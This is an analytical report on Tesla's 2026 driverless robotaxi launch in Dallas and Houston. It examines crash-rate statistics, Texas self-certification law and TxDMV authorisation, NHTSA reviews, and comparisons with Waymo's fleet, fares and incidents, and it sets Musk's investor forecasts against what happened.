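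Tesla's record is too short for the same analysis. Motorhead found one crash with hospitalization in nearly 2 million driverless miles. With only one event, the 95 percent range for the true rate runs from one per 360,000 miles to one per 79 million. If none of the driverless crashes caused a serious injury, one could say with similar confidence only that serious-injury crashes happen less often than about once every 670,000 miles. A service with a rate below that limit could still be much more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

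Tesla's figure of about 608,000 driverless miles in Dallas and the three known crash reports there give a rough estimate of one crash per 200,000 miles, a lower rate than for the driverless fleet as a whole. But the uncertainty range is about 69,000 to 980,000 miles per crash, and three more Dallas crashes among the reports from July to September would halve the estimated miles per crash.

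## Who decides whether a driverless taxi may operate in Texas?

No Texas authority had to examine Tesla's crash record before the company launched in Dallas and Houston. Tesla decided for itself that its cars were ready, and the two cities had no power to refuse them. The state began requiring authorisation for driverless taxis 40 days after the launch, and it still relies on each company to vouch for its own cars. Officials mostly act after something goes seriously wrong.

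### The law on launch day

Texas took the decision away from its cities in 2017. Senate Bill 2205 barred cities and state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles, according to the original text in LegalFix's *Section 545.452. Subchapter and Department Govern Exclusively* (2019). The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page confirms that the law placed oversight with the state. The legislature has amended the section twice since 2017, but the current text still bans city rules, as Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes § 545.452* (2026) shows.

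The 2017 law let a car drive itself with nobody inside if the car could obey traffic law and had a recording device, a Texas registration and insurance. Its automated driving system also had to comply with federal law. The company did not have to apply for anything. In 2021 the legislature exempted cars designed only for automated driving from state equipment rules meant for human drivers, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's page *Current Texas laws*.

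Tesla needed one permit, the same kind that Uber and Lyft hold. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 2402. Transportation Network and Delivery Network Companies* requires a company that sells rides through an app to have a state licence, and since September 2025 this has included rides in automated vehicles. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation* (2025) reported that Tesla Robotaxi LLC had joined the state's list of licensed companies in August 2025. Gullapalli's *Tesla secures rideshare licence in Texas for robotaxi service* (2025) reported that the licence ran until August 6, 2026, so it covered the April launch in Dallas and Houston.

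This licence regulates the business more than the driving. A ride-hailing company must show its rates before the passenger gets in, identify the car by model and licence plate, and send an itemised receipt. Tesla announced no prices on April 18, but it had to show them in the app. The state must license any company that meets the requirements and pays the fee. Automated cars are exempt from rules that make sense only for a human driver, and they don't need the four doors that other ride-hailing cars must have.

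Under the same chapter, cities may not tax ride-hailing companies, license them or set their fares. Cities may still apply ordinary traffic rules to the cars, and airports may set conditions and charge fees.

Texas is typical in giving cities no power to regulate robotaxis. In July 2026, none of the 12 American cities where robotaxis operated had that power, according to OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026).

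### Forty days early

The Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807* in 2025, by 30 votes to 1 in the Senate and 96 to 42 in the House. The law requires a company to get authorisation from TxDMV, the state's motor vehicle department, before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, but it did not require companies to comply until 90 days after the detailed rules took effect.

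| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | Senate Bill 2807 took effect |
| February 27, 2026 | The final rules took effect |
| April 18, 2026 | Tesla launched in Dallas and Houston |
| April 21, 2026 | TxDMV announced that companies could apply |
| May 14, 2026 | TxDMV authorised Tesla Robotaxi, LLC |
| May 28, 2026 | Authorisation became compulsory |

TxDMV made the April 21 announcement in *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026) is the source for Tesla's date.

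It is therefore very unlikely that Tesla held an authorisation when it launched. It could have waited for one, but its competitors had not waited either. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in early March that Waymo had already put its cars on the road in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

In June 2025, seven Democratic state lawmakers cited the new law in asking Tesla to delay its Austin launch, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla robotaxi*. They expected the law to take effect on September 1, about ten weeks later. But waiting until authorisation became compulsory would have delayed Tesla by 11 months, because of the 90-day rule and the time it took to write the regulations.

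### What the company declares

To get an authorisation, a company gives its contact details and the identification number, year, make and model of each car. The company or the manufacturer then signs a statement that each car:

- can obey Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law, including safety standards;
- can bring itself to a stable stop if the system fails;
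- has a Texas title and registration;
- has the insurance that the law requires.

The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, a plan for emergency crews. TxDMV checks the application and must approve it if it meets these requirements. The authorisation does not expire. A company that operates without authorisation commits a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

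TxDMV does not test the cars. When it consulted the public on its rules, one person proposed requiring autonomous vehicles to pass a driving test. The department replied that this was outside its powers (TxDMV, *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles*, 2025).

The Level 4 requirement comes from the law's definition of an automated motor vehicle, whose system must be capable of Level 4 or 5 under SAE International's 2021 standard. None of the six statements mentions it. Austin asked TxDMV to make applicants state their level, but the department said it had no authority to do so. Tesla therefore declared Level 4 simply by applying for the authorisation. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, so officials have little means of checking whether a vehicle meets the requirement.

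The law also defines a "human driver" as a person in the car who controls at least part of the driving. Austin asked whether this included someone driving remotely, and TxDMV said it did not. Tesla therefore needs authorisation for a car with empty front seats even if its staff sometimes steer it remotely.

The law also counts monitoring the road as part of the driving task, so Tesla could argue that a safety monitor in the passenger seat is a human driver and that the car therefore needs no authorisation. This matters less in Dallas and Houston, where the cars apparently ran without monitors from the start.

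### The plan for emergency crews

The law requires a company to provide a plan that explains how to reach a support specialist whenever the car is operating, how to move and tow the car safely, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. Tesla's manual covers all of this. The Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, lists it among 18 plans in *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The law does not require the police to approve the plan or the company to train anyone.

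Tesla did more in Dallas than the law required at the time. *Launch of Tesla Robotaxi Services* (Rastogi, 2026), a memo from an assistant city manager to the mayor and council, reported that Tesla had told the city's transportation director about its plans before the launch. Tesla had also met emergency crews to go through the manual. Hands-on training for police officers and firefighters was still to come when Rastogi wrote the memo, six days after the launch.

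During the consultation, Austin proposed that companies should have to train local crews before deploying any cars, and give cities a contact who could be reached at any hour to close an area in an emergency. TxDMV rejected both ideas as outside its authority. Tesla offers both training and an emergency phone line, but the state's rules would not stop another company from launching without offering the training.

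### When TxDMV can step in

TxDMV can suspend an authorisation immediately if a company fails to keep its paperwork current. Companies have 30 days to report a material change, such as an added car, and normally five days to answer a request for an updated document. Once the company sends the document, the department must promptly lift the suspension.

If the problem is dangerous driving, the process is slower:

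1. TxDMV must find that a car is unsafe and endangers the public. It then sends the company the evidence and gives it a reasonable period to correct the problem.
2. The company can end the matter by fixing the problem and certifying that it has done so, with an explanation of how.
3. If it doesn't, TxDMV decides to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has another 10 days to complete it.
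4. The penalty takes effect only after this stage. The company can then request a hearing, and if the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final decision, the penalty lapses automatically.

A company that contests a decision can therefore keep the car running for up to 20 days after the correction period ends. TxDMV also reads the law as giving it power over individual vehicles, not whole fleets. That power is better suited to a problem with one car, such as a worn brake, than to a software fault that every car shares, though the department could presumably send a notice for each car.

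The threshold for acting is also high. Under the law, a car endangers the public if its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) defines this as death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or the lasting loss or impairment of a bodily function. Hitting a parking-lot chain at 5 mph would almost certainly not meet that standard, but running red lights might, even without a crash, because the injury only has to be likely.

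Anyone can send TxDMV a complaint through its website. The department opened this process when it began enforcing the law, according to its announcement, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). TxDMV warns that it is unlikely to act on complaints about anything less than serious injury. By September 1, the state had published no closed complaints against Tesla, according to Platform Aeronaut. This is weak evidence of safe driving, since the process was three months old and the public record includes only closed complaints.

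If a driverless taxi breaks a traffic law, police officers can ticket the company that holds the authorisation.

Local records are not much help in judging the cars. The city of Houston told ABC13, a local television station, that it has no public dashboard of incidents involving autonomous vehicles (Miller, 2026, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*). Austin has one, but in early June it showed only one collision so far in 2026, although Tesla alone had reported at least three crashes there to NHTSA between January and March.

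### What the federal government does

Car makers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale. It can investigate a suspected defect afterwards and order a recall if it finds one.

NHTSA began asking about the Austin service soon after it opened. On July 1, 2025, the head of its defects office wrote to ask Tesla for information including the fleet's size, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla answered in meetings and asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, and the agency released no public version. NHTSA may therefore have known the number of cars long before anyone else outside Tesla.

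On September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit query into how the company had certified them. The agency is examining the technical data behind the certification and how much it relied on Tesla's judgment that some federal standards do not apply to a car without the usual controls and mirrors.

The query does not establish that the Cybercab breaks any standard or is dangerous. A finding against the car would still matter in Texas, because Tesla has declared to the state that its cars' driving systems comply with federal law, and the Texas exemption for cars without human controls covers only state rules. The query does not cover the Model Ys that Tesla launched with in Dallas and Houston.

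On October 9, NHTSA opened a second review, which does cover the Model Y. A member of the public had petitioned the agency to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. The agency's summary lists no crashes or injuries. So far NHTSA has agreed only to evaluate the allegation and decide whether to grant the petition. It has not found that the cars were speeding, or that any speeding came from a defect.

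If the videos do show speeding, a lack of information may not explain it, at least in Austin. Streetsblog USA (2025) reported that the city's autonomous vehicle working group had given Tesla maps of schools and school zones around the time of the first launch. But a car also needs to know when a school zone is active, which a map of the zone's location doesn't show.

### Should companies certify themselves?

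One reason to let companies certify themselves is that officials have no good test of their own. Tesla's cars complete most ordinary trips without trouble, so an examiner who watched one for an hour would probably miss its rare dangerous mistakes. A pass might reassure the public without proving much. The company has far more data than any examiner could collect, and the state can hold it to its signed statement. Manufacturers already certify their own cars under federal safety rules.

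Delaying driverless cars also leaves people at greater risk if the cars are safer than human drivers. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made this argument in February 2026, saying the data increasingly shows that advanced autonomous vehicles prevent serious injuries, according to Miller. But the strongest published data comes from Waymo, and Texas officials can't use it to determine whether Tesla's cars are equally safe.

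The main objection is that the company with the best information also has the most to gain from a favourable answer, and Texas does not ask it for the evidence behind its statements. The state's high threshold for intervening makes this worse. Serious injuries are rare even among bad drivers, so a small service twice as dangerous as an average driver could run for a long time before causing an injury that clearly met the threshold.

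Tesla's record gives some reason for caution too. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the company had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. Tesla has since changed its wording, according to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Although the finding concerned advertising rather than a signed declaration to a regulator, it was about how much the software can do by itself, which Texas trusts Tesla to report.

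During the consultation, Dallas asked that applicants be required to submit their crash history and proof that they had coordinated with local people, and that the state be able to suspend an authorisation quickly. TxDMV replied that the law did not allow it to demand the crash history or the proof of coordination, and pointed to its existing powers on suspension. Tesla could provide a crash history with little extra work, since it already files crash reports with NHTSA. Dallas also asked for public information about approved operators, which the state now provides in an online register.

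The legislature could change the law, and a Texas Senate committee has been studying it. In August, a comment to the committee from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, addressed the state's programme. *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026) argued that three months was too short to judge the programme and recommended that the state first collect good data, above all from its reviews of complaints. The programme was indeed too new to judge by results, but complaints about serious injuries cannot show how often the cars crash, and Texas does not require companies to report their mileage.

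### What other states do

In California, Tesla's taxis had human drivers because the company lacked the state's permits for autonomous service. DSHR's Blog (2026), a personal blog critical of Tesla, reports three first-hand sightings of a Cybercab there by February, each with a human using a steering wheel and pedals. The lack of permits doesn't mean that California tested Tesla's system and rejected it.

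In August 2026, Nevada's transportation commissioners voted unanimously to let Tesla, Waymo and a third company carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) attached conditions, including limits on where and when the cars may drive. Tesla's permit shows that a public vote does not necessarily keep a company out.

Other proposals are stricter. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) described a New Jersey bill that would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would exclude Tesla's current cars. A bill in Washington, D.C., would limit the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile.

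### What city officials and the public think

Dallas officials welcomed Tesla. Rastogi wrote that the launch and the planned citywide expansion strengthened Dallas's position as a "forward-thinking technology and mobility hub". The welcome is consistent with the city's earlier request for stricter rules, since a city can want both the service and more information about it.

The comments from Houston officials were about companies other than Tesla. When Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, was preparing to launch in Houston, Jesse Bounds of the mayor's office said the city had "no regulatory authority" over autonomous vehicles, according to Houston Public Media's *A 2017 Texas law prohibits Houston officials from regulating driverless vehicles*. In May 2025, Mayor John Whitmire's office said Waymo had begun testing without telling the office in advance, according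 to Axios' *Waymo begins testing robotaxis in Houston* (2025). Companies could choose whether to give the kind of advance notice Dallas received.

A poll published in June 2026 suggests that many residents are much less comfortable with the cars than Dallas officials are. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reported these results:

| Share of those polled who | Austin | Dallas | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider autonomous vehicles safe | 36% | 25% | 22% |
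| Want Tesla's authorisation revoked until it can show the service is safe | 73% | 60% | 65% |

About 80 percent said they were concerned about Tesla's safety performance. At least 80 percent in each city wanted companies to report all collisions to government agencies, which is somewhat more than federal rules require.

The poll's sponsor was Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US), which campaigns for stricter rules, CBT News reported. FOX 4 gave neither the number of people polled nor the exact questions. Even if the poll included 400 people in each city, sampling error could shift each figure by about five points, which may explain the difference between Dallas and Houston. The wording could have affected the results more. SAVE-US cited 14 Tesla crashes when it presented the results, and if the pollsters mentioned those crashes before asking about revocation,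 more people would probably have said yes.

Respondents in Austin were the most likely to call autonomous vehicles safe and also the most likely to want Tesla's service stopped. They had lived with both Tesla's and Waymo's cars for longer than people in the other two cities, so they may have been judging Tesla separately from the technology.

Polls from other organisations also found unease about driverless cars in general. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, seven in ten American adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one, according to Fortune (2026).

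In RABA Research's *RABA Texas Survey* (2023), 82 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that driverless vehicles threatened public safety, and 80 percent supported a proposal to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle on Texas highways. The question offered only yes or no, which probably raised both figures by forcing undecided people to choose. Two years later, the legislature kept the rule allowing cars to drive themselves with nobody inside.

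## How did Tesla's service compare with Waymo's and with ordinary ride-hailing?

In April 2026 Waymo had far more cars than Tesla in Dallas and Houston, but only people it had invited could book one. Tesla let anyone try, and the few fares on record were much lower than Waymo's. Uber was quicker than Tesla's service and reached much more of both cities. By October Tesla was driving about as many miles as Waymo in Austin, but only a seventh as many nationally.

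### How Waymo entered the three cities

Waymo began in Austin in 2025 through a partnership with Uber, and customers there have to order its cars in Uber's app. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that this will change in January 2028, when Waymo launches its own app in the city. In Dallas, Waymo planned from the start to use its own app and have the car-rental company Avis Budget Group manage the fleet, according to *Waymo Plans to Dispatch Robotaxis in Dallas Next Year* (Transport Topics).

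Waymo opened to the public in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks before Tesla's launch in Dallas and Houston. It had been testing in Houston since at least May 2025. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* says that tens of thousands of people in the four cities had already downloaded the app, and that the company was inviting some of them to ride and would add others gradually.

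Waymo's Dallas service was invitation-only for more than five months. Waymo opened it to everyone on August 4, after carrying nearly 150,000 riders from its waiting list, according to the company's *From the road* (2026).

### The two services in April

Waymo's first zones in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio each covered 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). They were about the same size as Tesla's or somewhat larger. The fleets differed much more in size. A company spokesperson said dozens of Waymos would operate in Houston, with more to come, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026).

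| April 2026 | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas service area | About 31 square miles | 25 to 60 square miles |
| Houston service area | About 25 square miles, in the suburbs | 23 to 25 square miles, including downtown |
| Cars in Houston | One to three | Dozens |
| Cars in Austin | 40 to 50, about a dozen of them driverless | About 300, all driverless |
| Who could book in Dallas and Houston | Anyone in the area with the app | Invited riders |

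The spokesperson's figure is another reason to doubt Robotaxi Tracker's count of a single Waymo in Houston in April. If "dozens" meant at least 24, Waymo had about one car per square mile, while Tesla had at most one for every eight square miles.

Tesla's service was formally open to more people, but an invited Waymo customer probably had a better chance of getting a ride. Both companies had to ration a limited number of cars. Waymo limited the number of customers, while Tesla turned people away with app messages about high demand.

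Waymo also seems to have offered longer hours. It said its planned Dallas service would run 24 hours a day, according to WardsAuto. Tesla's cars in Dallas evidently still stopped at night in August.

Dallas Express reported that Waymo had 300 cars in Austin, where both companies had been running for months. The Star-Telegram reported that the average wait for one was three to six minutes in normal periods and 10 to 15 minutes at peak times. At peak times, a Waymo took about as long to arrive as the quicker of the two Teslas that Austin American-Statesman reporters ordered.

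### What a ride cost

Tesla published no price list for the new cities, so the evidence on fares comes from riders. *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators* (Alvarez, 2026) compared the fare for one seven-minute Dallas ride with Waymo's price for the same trip. By May 3, riders had logged 29 Dallas trips on Robotaxi Tracker, and Dallas Express reported the averages.

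| Dallas fare | Distance | Price | Price per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, one ride | 2.25 miles | $6.15 | $2.73 |
| Waymo, same trip | 2.25 miles | About $13.93 | $6.19 |
| Tesla, average of 29 rides | 4.3 miles | $9.81 | $2.28 |

Tesla was 56 percent cheaper than Waymo on the one trip with a price for both companies. One trip can't show the usual difference, because the gap might have been much smaller at another hour or over a longer distance.

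Short trips can also exaggerate the difference if one company has a high starting charge. If Tesla's fare was a fixed charge plus a constant rate per mile, the two Tesla rows imply a modest starting charge of about $2.13 and a rate of about $1.79 per mile. This formula is a guess, since a straight line fits any two points, but it would explain why the longer rides cost less per mile.

The average of 29 rides is better evidence of what Tesla charged, but the sample is small. The riders chose to log their trips, and a few enthusiasts may have taken most of them. The average also does not show how much fares varied. The site listed 52 Houston rides, but Dallas Express did not give their average fare.

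Neither article gives an Uber price for the same trips, so the fares can't be compared directly with ordinary ride-hailing. *Riding the Future*, a local guide from GayDFW, describes Uber and Lyft as having the widest coverage, fastest availability and lowest base prices in the Dallas area, though prices can jump during big events. The guide is a weak source on prices because it lists no fares for comparable trips. Its description of availability is consistent with the Reuters test in May, in which Uber offered a car much sooner than Tesla did.

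The low fare may have been partly an introductory price, and it was weak evidence of Tesla's costs. With one to three cars in a city, the company could lose money on every trip and the total would still be small for it. Tesla was also turning customers away at these fares, which suggests it could have charged more.

Alvarez reported that some customers waited more than 20 minutes before they could book a Tesla. The Tesla passenger on the 2.25-mile trip saved $7.78 compared with Waymo. If getting a Tesla took 20 minutes longer, the saving would be worth it only to someone who valued their time at less than about $23 an hour.

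### Two ways to open a city

Waymo spends months preparing to enter a city and then starts with dozens of cars. Before it opened in Dallas and Houston, it had tested on their streets, arranged for another company to look after the Dallas cars, and begun working with local groups such as Downtown Dallas Inc. and Bike Houston. It calls this sequence its "market entry playbook". Tesla opened with one car in each city and added more after public rides began.

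Tesla also prepared, though less visibly. It briefed Dallas officials before the launch, and Alvarez, citing a tracker run by a Tesla enthusiast, reported that the company was hiring, testing or mapping in 39 cities. The two companies differ mainly in how much preparation they finish before taking their first passengers.

Waymo's approach gives customers a usable service from the beginning, and a large fleet reveals rare problems sooner. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles. One taxi driving 150 miles a day would take almost two years, on average, to make that mistake, while thirty would take about three weeks. Tesla can also learn from Austin and from its customers' cars, but those miles won't reveal a problem specific to Houston.

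The drawback is that Waymo has to pay for cars, depots and staff before it knows how many people will ride. A fault in its software also affects many more vehicles at once.

Tesla's approach costs little to start and is easy to reverse. If the software performs badly in a new city, one car can make only a limited number of mistakes before the company withdraws it. But one car also drives so little that a month without incidents is very little evidence that a hundred cars would be safe. Most people who open the app will not get a car, so many customers have a bad first experience.

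The results in Dallas favour Waymo, at least through the summer. Tesla reported 608,130 driverless miles there by October 18. At the average trip length of 4.3 miles, that would be about 141,000 trips, even if the cars had never driven empty. Waymo had carried more individual people than that by early August, while it was still limiting who could ride.

This doesn't prove that preparation was the better investment. Waymo started earlier, had many years of driverless experience and could supply cars from a fleet of thousands. If Tesla's software works safely in new cities with little local preparation, Tesla could eventually expand at much lower cost.

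### Waymo's failures on Texas roads

Waymo made serious mistakes in Texas and elsewhere despite its preparation. Some involved the kind of local knowledge that months of testing should provide.

On March 17, three weeks after Waymo's Houston service opened, one of its cars tried to turn the wrong way into a reversible lane downtown during the evening rush. Waymo said the car was turning west onto St. Joseph Parkway while the lane was running east (Willis, 2026, *Video shows a Waymo vehicle trying to drive the wrong way*). The car stopped and blocked traffic, and a driver behind it needed about five minutes to get around. Remote staff then helped it back out.

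Reversible lanes are hard for a system that relies on maps, because the car has to know which way traffic is running at that hour as well as where the lane is. Residents of another part of Houston complained that Waymos regularly stopped near railroad tracks and boxed in other drivers, who could not turn around when a train stalled.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has been monitoring automated cars in Austin that illegally pass stopped school buses. One was a Waymo that passed a bus while pupils were boarding on the morning of January 12, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On March 1, another Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in which three people died. The ambulance had to reroute, but The Texas Tribune reported that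 the encounter was not a significant hindrance.

On April 20, two days after Tesla's launch, floodwater swept an empty Waymo into Salado Creek in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reported that the car had detected the flooded road, slowed down and kept going. Waymo then recalled up to 3,791 cars. ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reported from the recall documents that on faster roads the software might slow for deep water but not stop.

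In May, Waymo paused its service in Dallas, Austin, Houston and San Antonio because of storms, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*. People Newspapers (2026) reported that a dashcam recorded a Waymo allegedly running a red light in Dallas that month.

### The withdrawal from freeways

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is more worrying than any single incident because it recurred after the company tried to fix it. On May 21 Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide while it updated its software for construction zones (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). The rides later resumed. On November 5 three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

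California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped its commercial freeway rides everywhere the same day, as ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported. Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. The company said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

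Waymo announced two recalls on November 20, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One was for cars driving into closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars not staying stopped when a police officer signalled them to. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

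The withdrawal affected Austin more than Dallas or Houston because Austin was the only Texas city where Waymo's customers could take freeway rides. Waymo had said in August that it would soon begin driverless freeway tests in Dallas, the last step before carrying passengers on freeways there.

Waymo has a longer list of public failures than Tesla partly because it drives many more miles and has attempted driving that Tesla mostly avoided. When Tesla's service opened in Dallas and Houston, it shut down in rain, so its cars were less likely to encounter a flood, and they generally stayed off highways. Waymo's published safety studies still show far fewer serious injuries than human drivers cause. But a low injury rate doesn't rule out a dangerous weakness in construction zones, especially if the cars have so far avoided hitting workers by luck.

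### The October week in Austin

In late October, Musk wrote that the competition with Waymo "was never a real contest", in response to a Robotaxi Tracker chart in which Tesla had overtaken Waymo in Austin. In the week ending October 18, Tesla reported 438,000 miles there without a safety monitor, 30 percent more than the week before. Waymo's figure was about 406,000.

Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the chart compared different periods. Tesla's figure was for its latest week, while Waymo's was a weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

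Waymo's mileage may have grown since then. The number of vehicles in its recalls rose by 18 percent between May and November. If its Austin mileage had risen by the same proportion, it would have reached about 480,000 miles a week, more than Tesla's total. But the new cars could have gone to other cities, so it's unclear from these figures which company was ahead in October. The figures do show that the two services had become similar in size in Austin, after differing greatly in April.

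The national totals were still very different:

| Driverless miles | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, per week | 438,000 | 406,000 |
| All cities, per week | 558,000 | 3.9 million |
| Period | Best week, October 2026 | Average, April to June 2026 |

Waymo drove about seven times as far as Tesla. Its Phoenix, Bay Area and Los Angeles services each covered more miles than Tesla's whole driverless network. Waymo's total since 2020 was 271.3 million miles.

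Tesla's growth was also concentrated in Austin, which accounted for nearly four-fifths of its driverless miles. Dallas, Houston and every other city together accounted for the remaining 120,000 or so miles a week. Six months after the launch, the two new Texas services were still a small part of Tesla's business.

### Other companies in Dallas and Houston

Avride, a self-driving company that works with Uber, began carrying passengers in Dallas on December 3, 2025, before either Waymo or Tesla. Its cars had a safety operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride after crashes in Dallas and Austin, many of them in Dallas. The agency wrote that the system's driving might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

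NHTSA cited 16 crashes involving Avride's cars, with one reported minor injury. Some of the cars changed lanes into other vehicles, and others failed to avoid something in the road, according to Carrier Management (2026). Avride replied that most of its cars were moving slowly and that other road users triggered many of the crashes. A trained operator was supervising at the wheel in every case, so human supervision doesn't prevent all such crashes.

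Lyft announced a competing Dallas service for later in 2026, according to Dallas Innovates' *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxi Service in Dallas*, and People Newspapers reported that Zoox also planned to serve the area.

Uber plans to launch a robotaxi service in Houston by mid-2027 with Lucid, which makes electric cars, and Nuro, which supplies the self-driving system. The plan resembles Waymo's approach more than Tesla's. The cars will use cameras, lidar and radar, and Uber has already secured a 50,000-square-foot depot, which will have 40 fast chargers and 15 maintenance bays (Gil, 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*). The three companies had nearly 100 test vehicles in California and Texas in June 2026. Houston will be their second market, after the San Francisco Bay Area.

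### What it means for human drivers

Tesla's first few cars could hardly have reduced the earnings of Uber and Lyft drivers in Dallas or Houston. At the average length of the logged Dallas trips, five busy taxis could carry perhaps 10 to 15 parties an hour. Waymo had nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas by August, so it is more likely to have taken a noticeable amount of work from drivers. But that total doesn't show how many riders would otherwise have paid a human driver, since some might have driven themselves or stayed at home.

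In Austin the competition is more direct, because Uber can send a Waymo to a customer who would previously have got a human driver. To measure the effect on drivers' pay, researchers would need hourly earnings from before and after the robotaxis arrived, with waiting time counted in the hours worked. They would also need to separate that effect from changes in Uber's rates and in the number of drivers.

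## Did the service grow as Tesla had told investors it would?

Tesla missed nearly every date it gave investors for expanding its robotaxi service. From July 2026, however, the service's driverless mileage grew faster than Tesla had forecast, and by December the fleet had gone from dozens of cars to more than a thousand. The service still earned almost nothing compared with the rest of Tesla's business.

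### Why a few cars mattered to investors

The launch mattered because investors expected a much larger service to follow. One car in each of two cities could not affect the finances of a company that sells more than 1.6 million vehicles a year. But in May, Reuters put Tesla's market value at $1.6 trillion, more than five times that of any other carmaker, and attributed much of it to investors' belief that a vast robotaxi fleet was coming soon.

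According to Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the company made about $3.9 billion in net income over the four quarters to March. Investors were valuing it at more than 400 times that amount, which is hard to justify by car sales alone. Some of that value reflected hopes for Tesla's other projects, such as its humanoid robot, Optimus.

Tesla published its first-quarter results on April 22, four days after the launch. It listed the Dallas and Houston service among the quarter's highlights, although the quarter had ended on March 31. A table in the update gave Austin, Dallas and Houston the same status, "Ramping Unsupervised", but didn't list the number of cars in each city, so investors couldn't tell from it that Austin had about a dozen driverless cars and the new cities had one to three each.

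### What Musk said on April 22

Musk was more cautious on that day's call with investors than he had been in 2025. He said the limiting factor was "rigorous validation; making sure things are completely safe" (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He hoped to have driverless cars operating in "a dozen or so states by the end of this year". He did not expect robotaxi revenue to be "super material" in 2026, but thought it would probably be significant in 2027.

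He also said Tesla would release the driverless software to car owners gradually because some places have a particularly complex intersection, bad road markings or difficult weather, and Tesla wanted to confirm that each area was safe first. This claim is more modest than his statement that the technology "works anywhere".

Musk's account of the safety record is harder to assess, partly because published versions of his words differ. In Alvarez's transcript, he said Tesla had not had "a single accident or injury" with the expansion, but Electrek quoted the phrase as "a single accidental injury". Tesla had reported at least 17 robotaxi crashes by then, so the transcript's wording is true only if he meant the driverless cars alone.

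### The forecasts and what happened

Fortune (2025), Teslarati and Quartz's *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost* reported several forecasts that Musk made on Tesla's quarterly calls in 2025. The table compares these and later forecasts with what happened.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Robotaxis affect Tesla's finances significantly by the second half of 2026 | No visible effect through September 2026 |
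| July 2025 | Service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Parts of two metropolitan areas, one of them with human drivers |
| October 2025 | Eight to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Two by then, and eight by mid-November 2026 |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | First public rides without a monitor in January 2026, in a small part of the city |
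| Before April 2026 | Five more cities in the first half of 2026 | Three opened in July, and two were still missing in mid-November |
| April 2026 | A dozen or so states by the end of 2026 | Three by mid-November, one of them with human drivers |
| April 2026 | Cybercab production starts slowly and climbs steeply towards the end of the year | 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas register by late November |
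| July 2026 | Driverless mileage keeps growing by more than 10 percent a week | About 17 percent a week through September |

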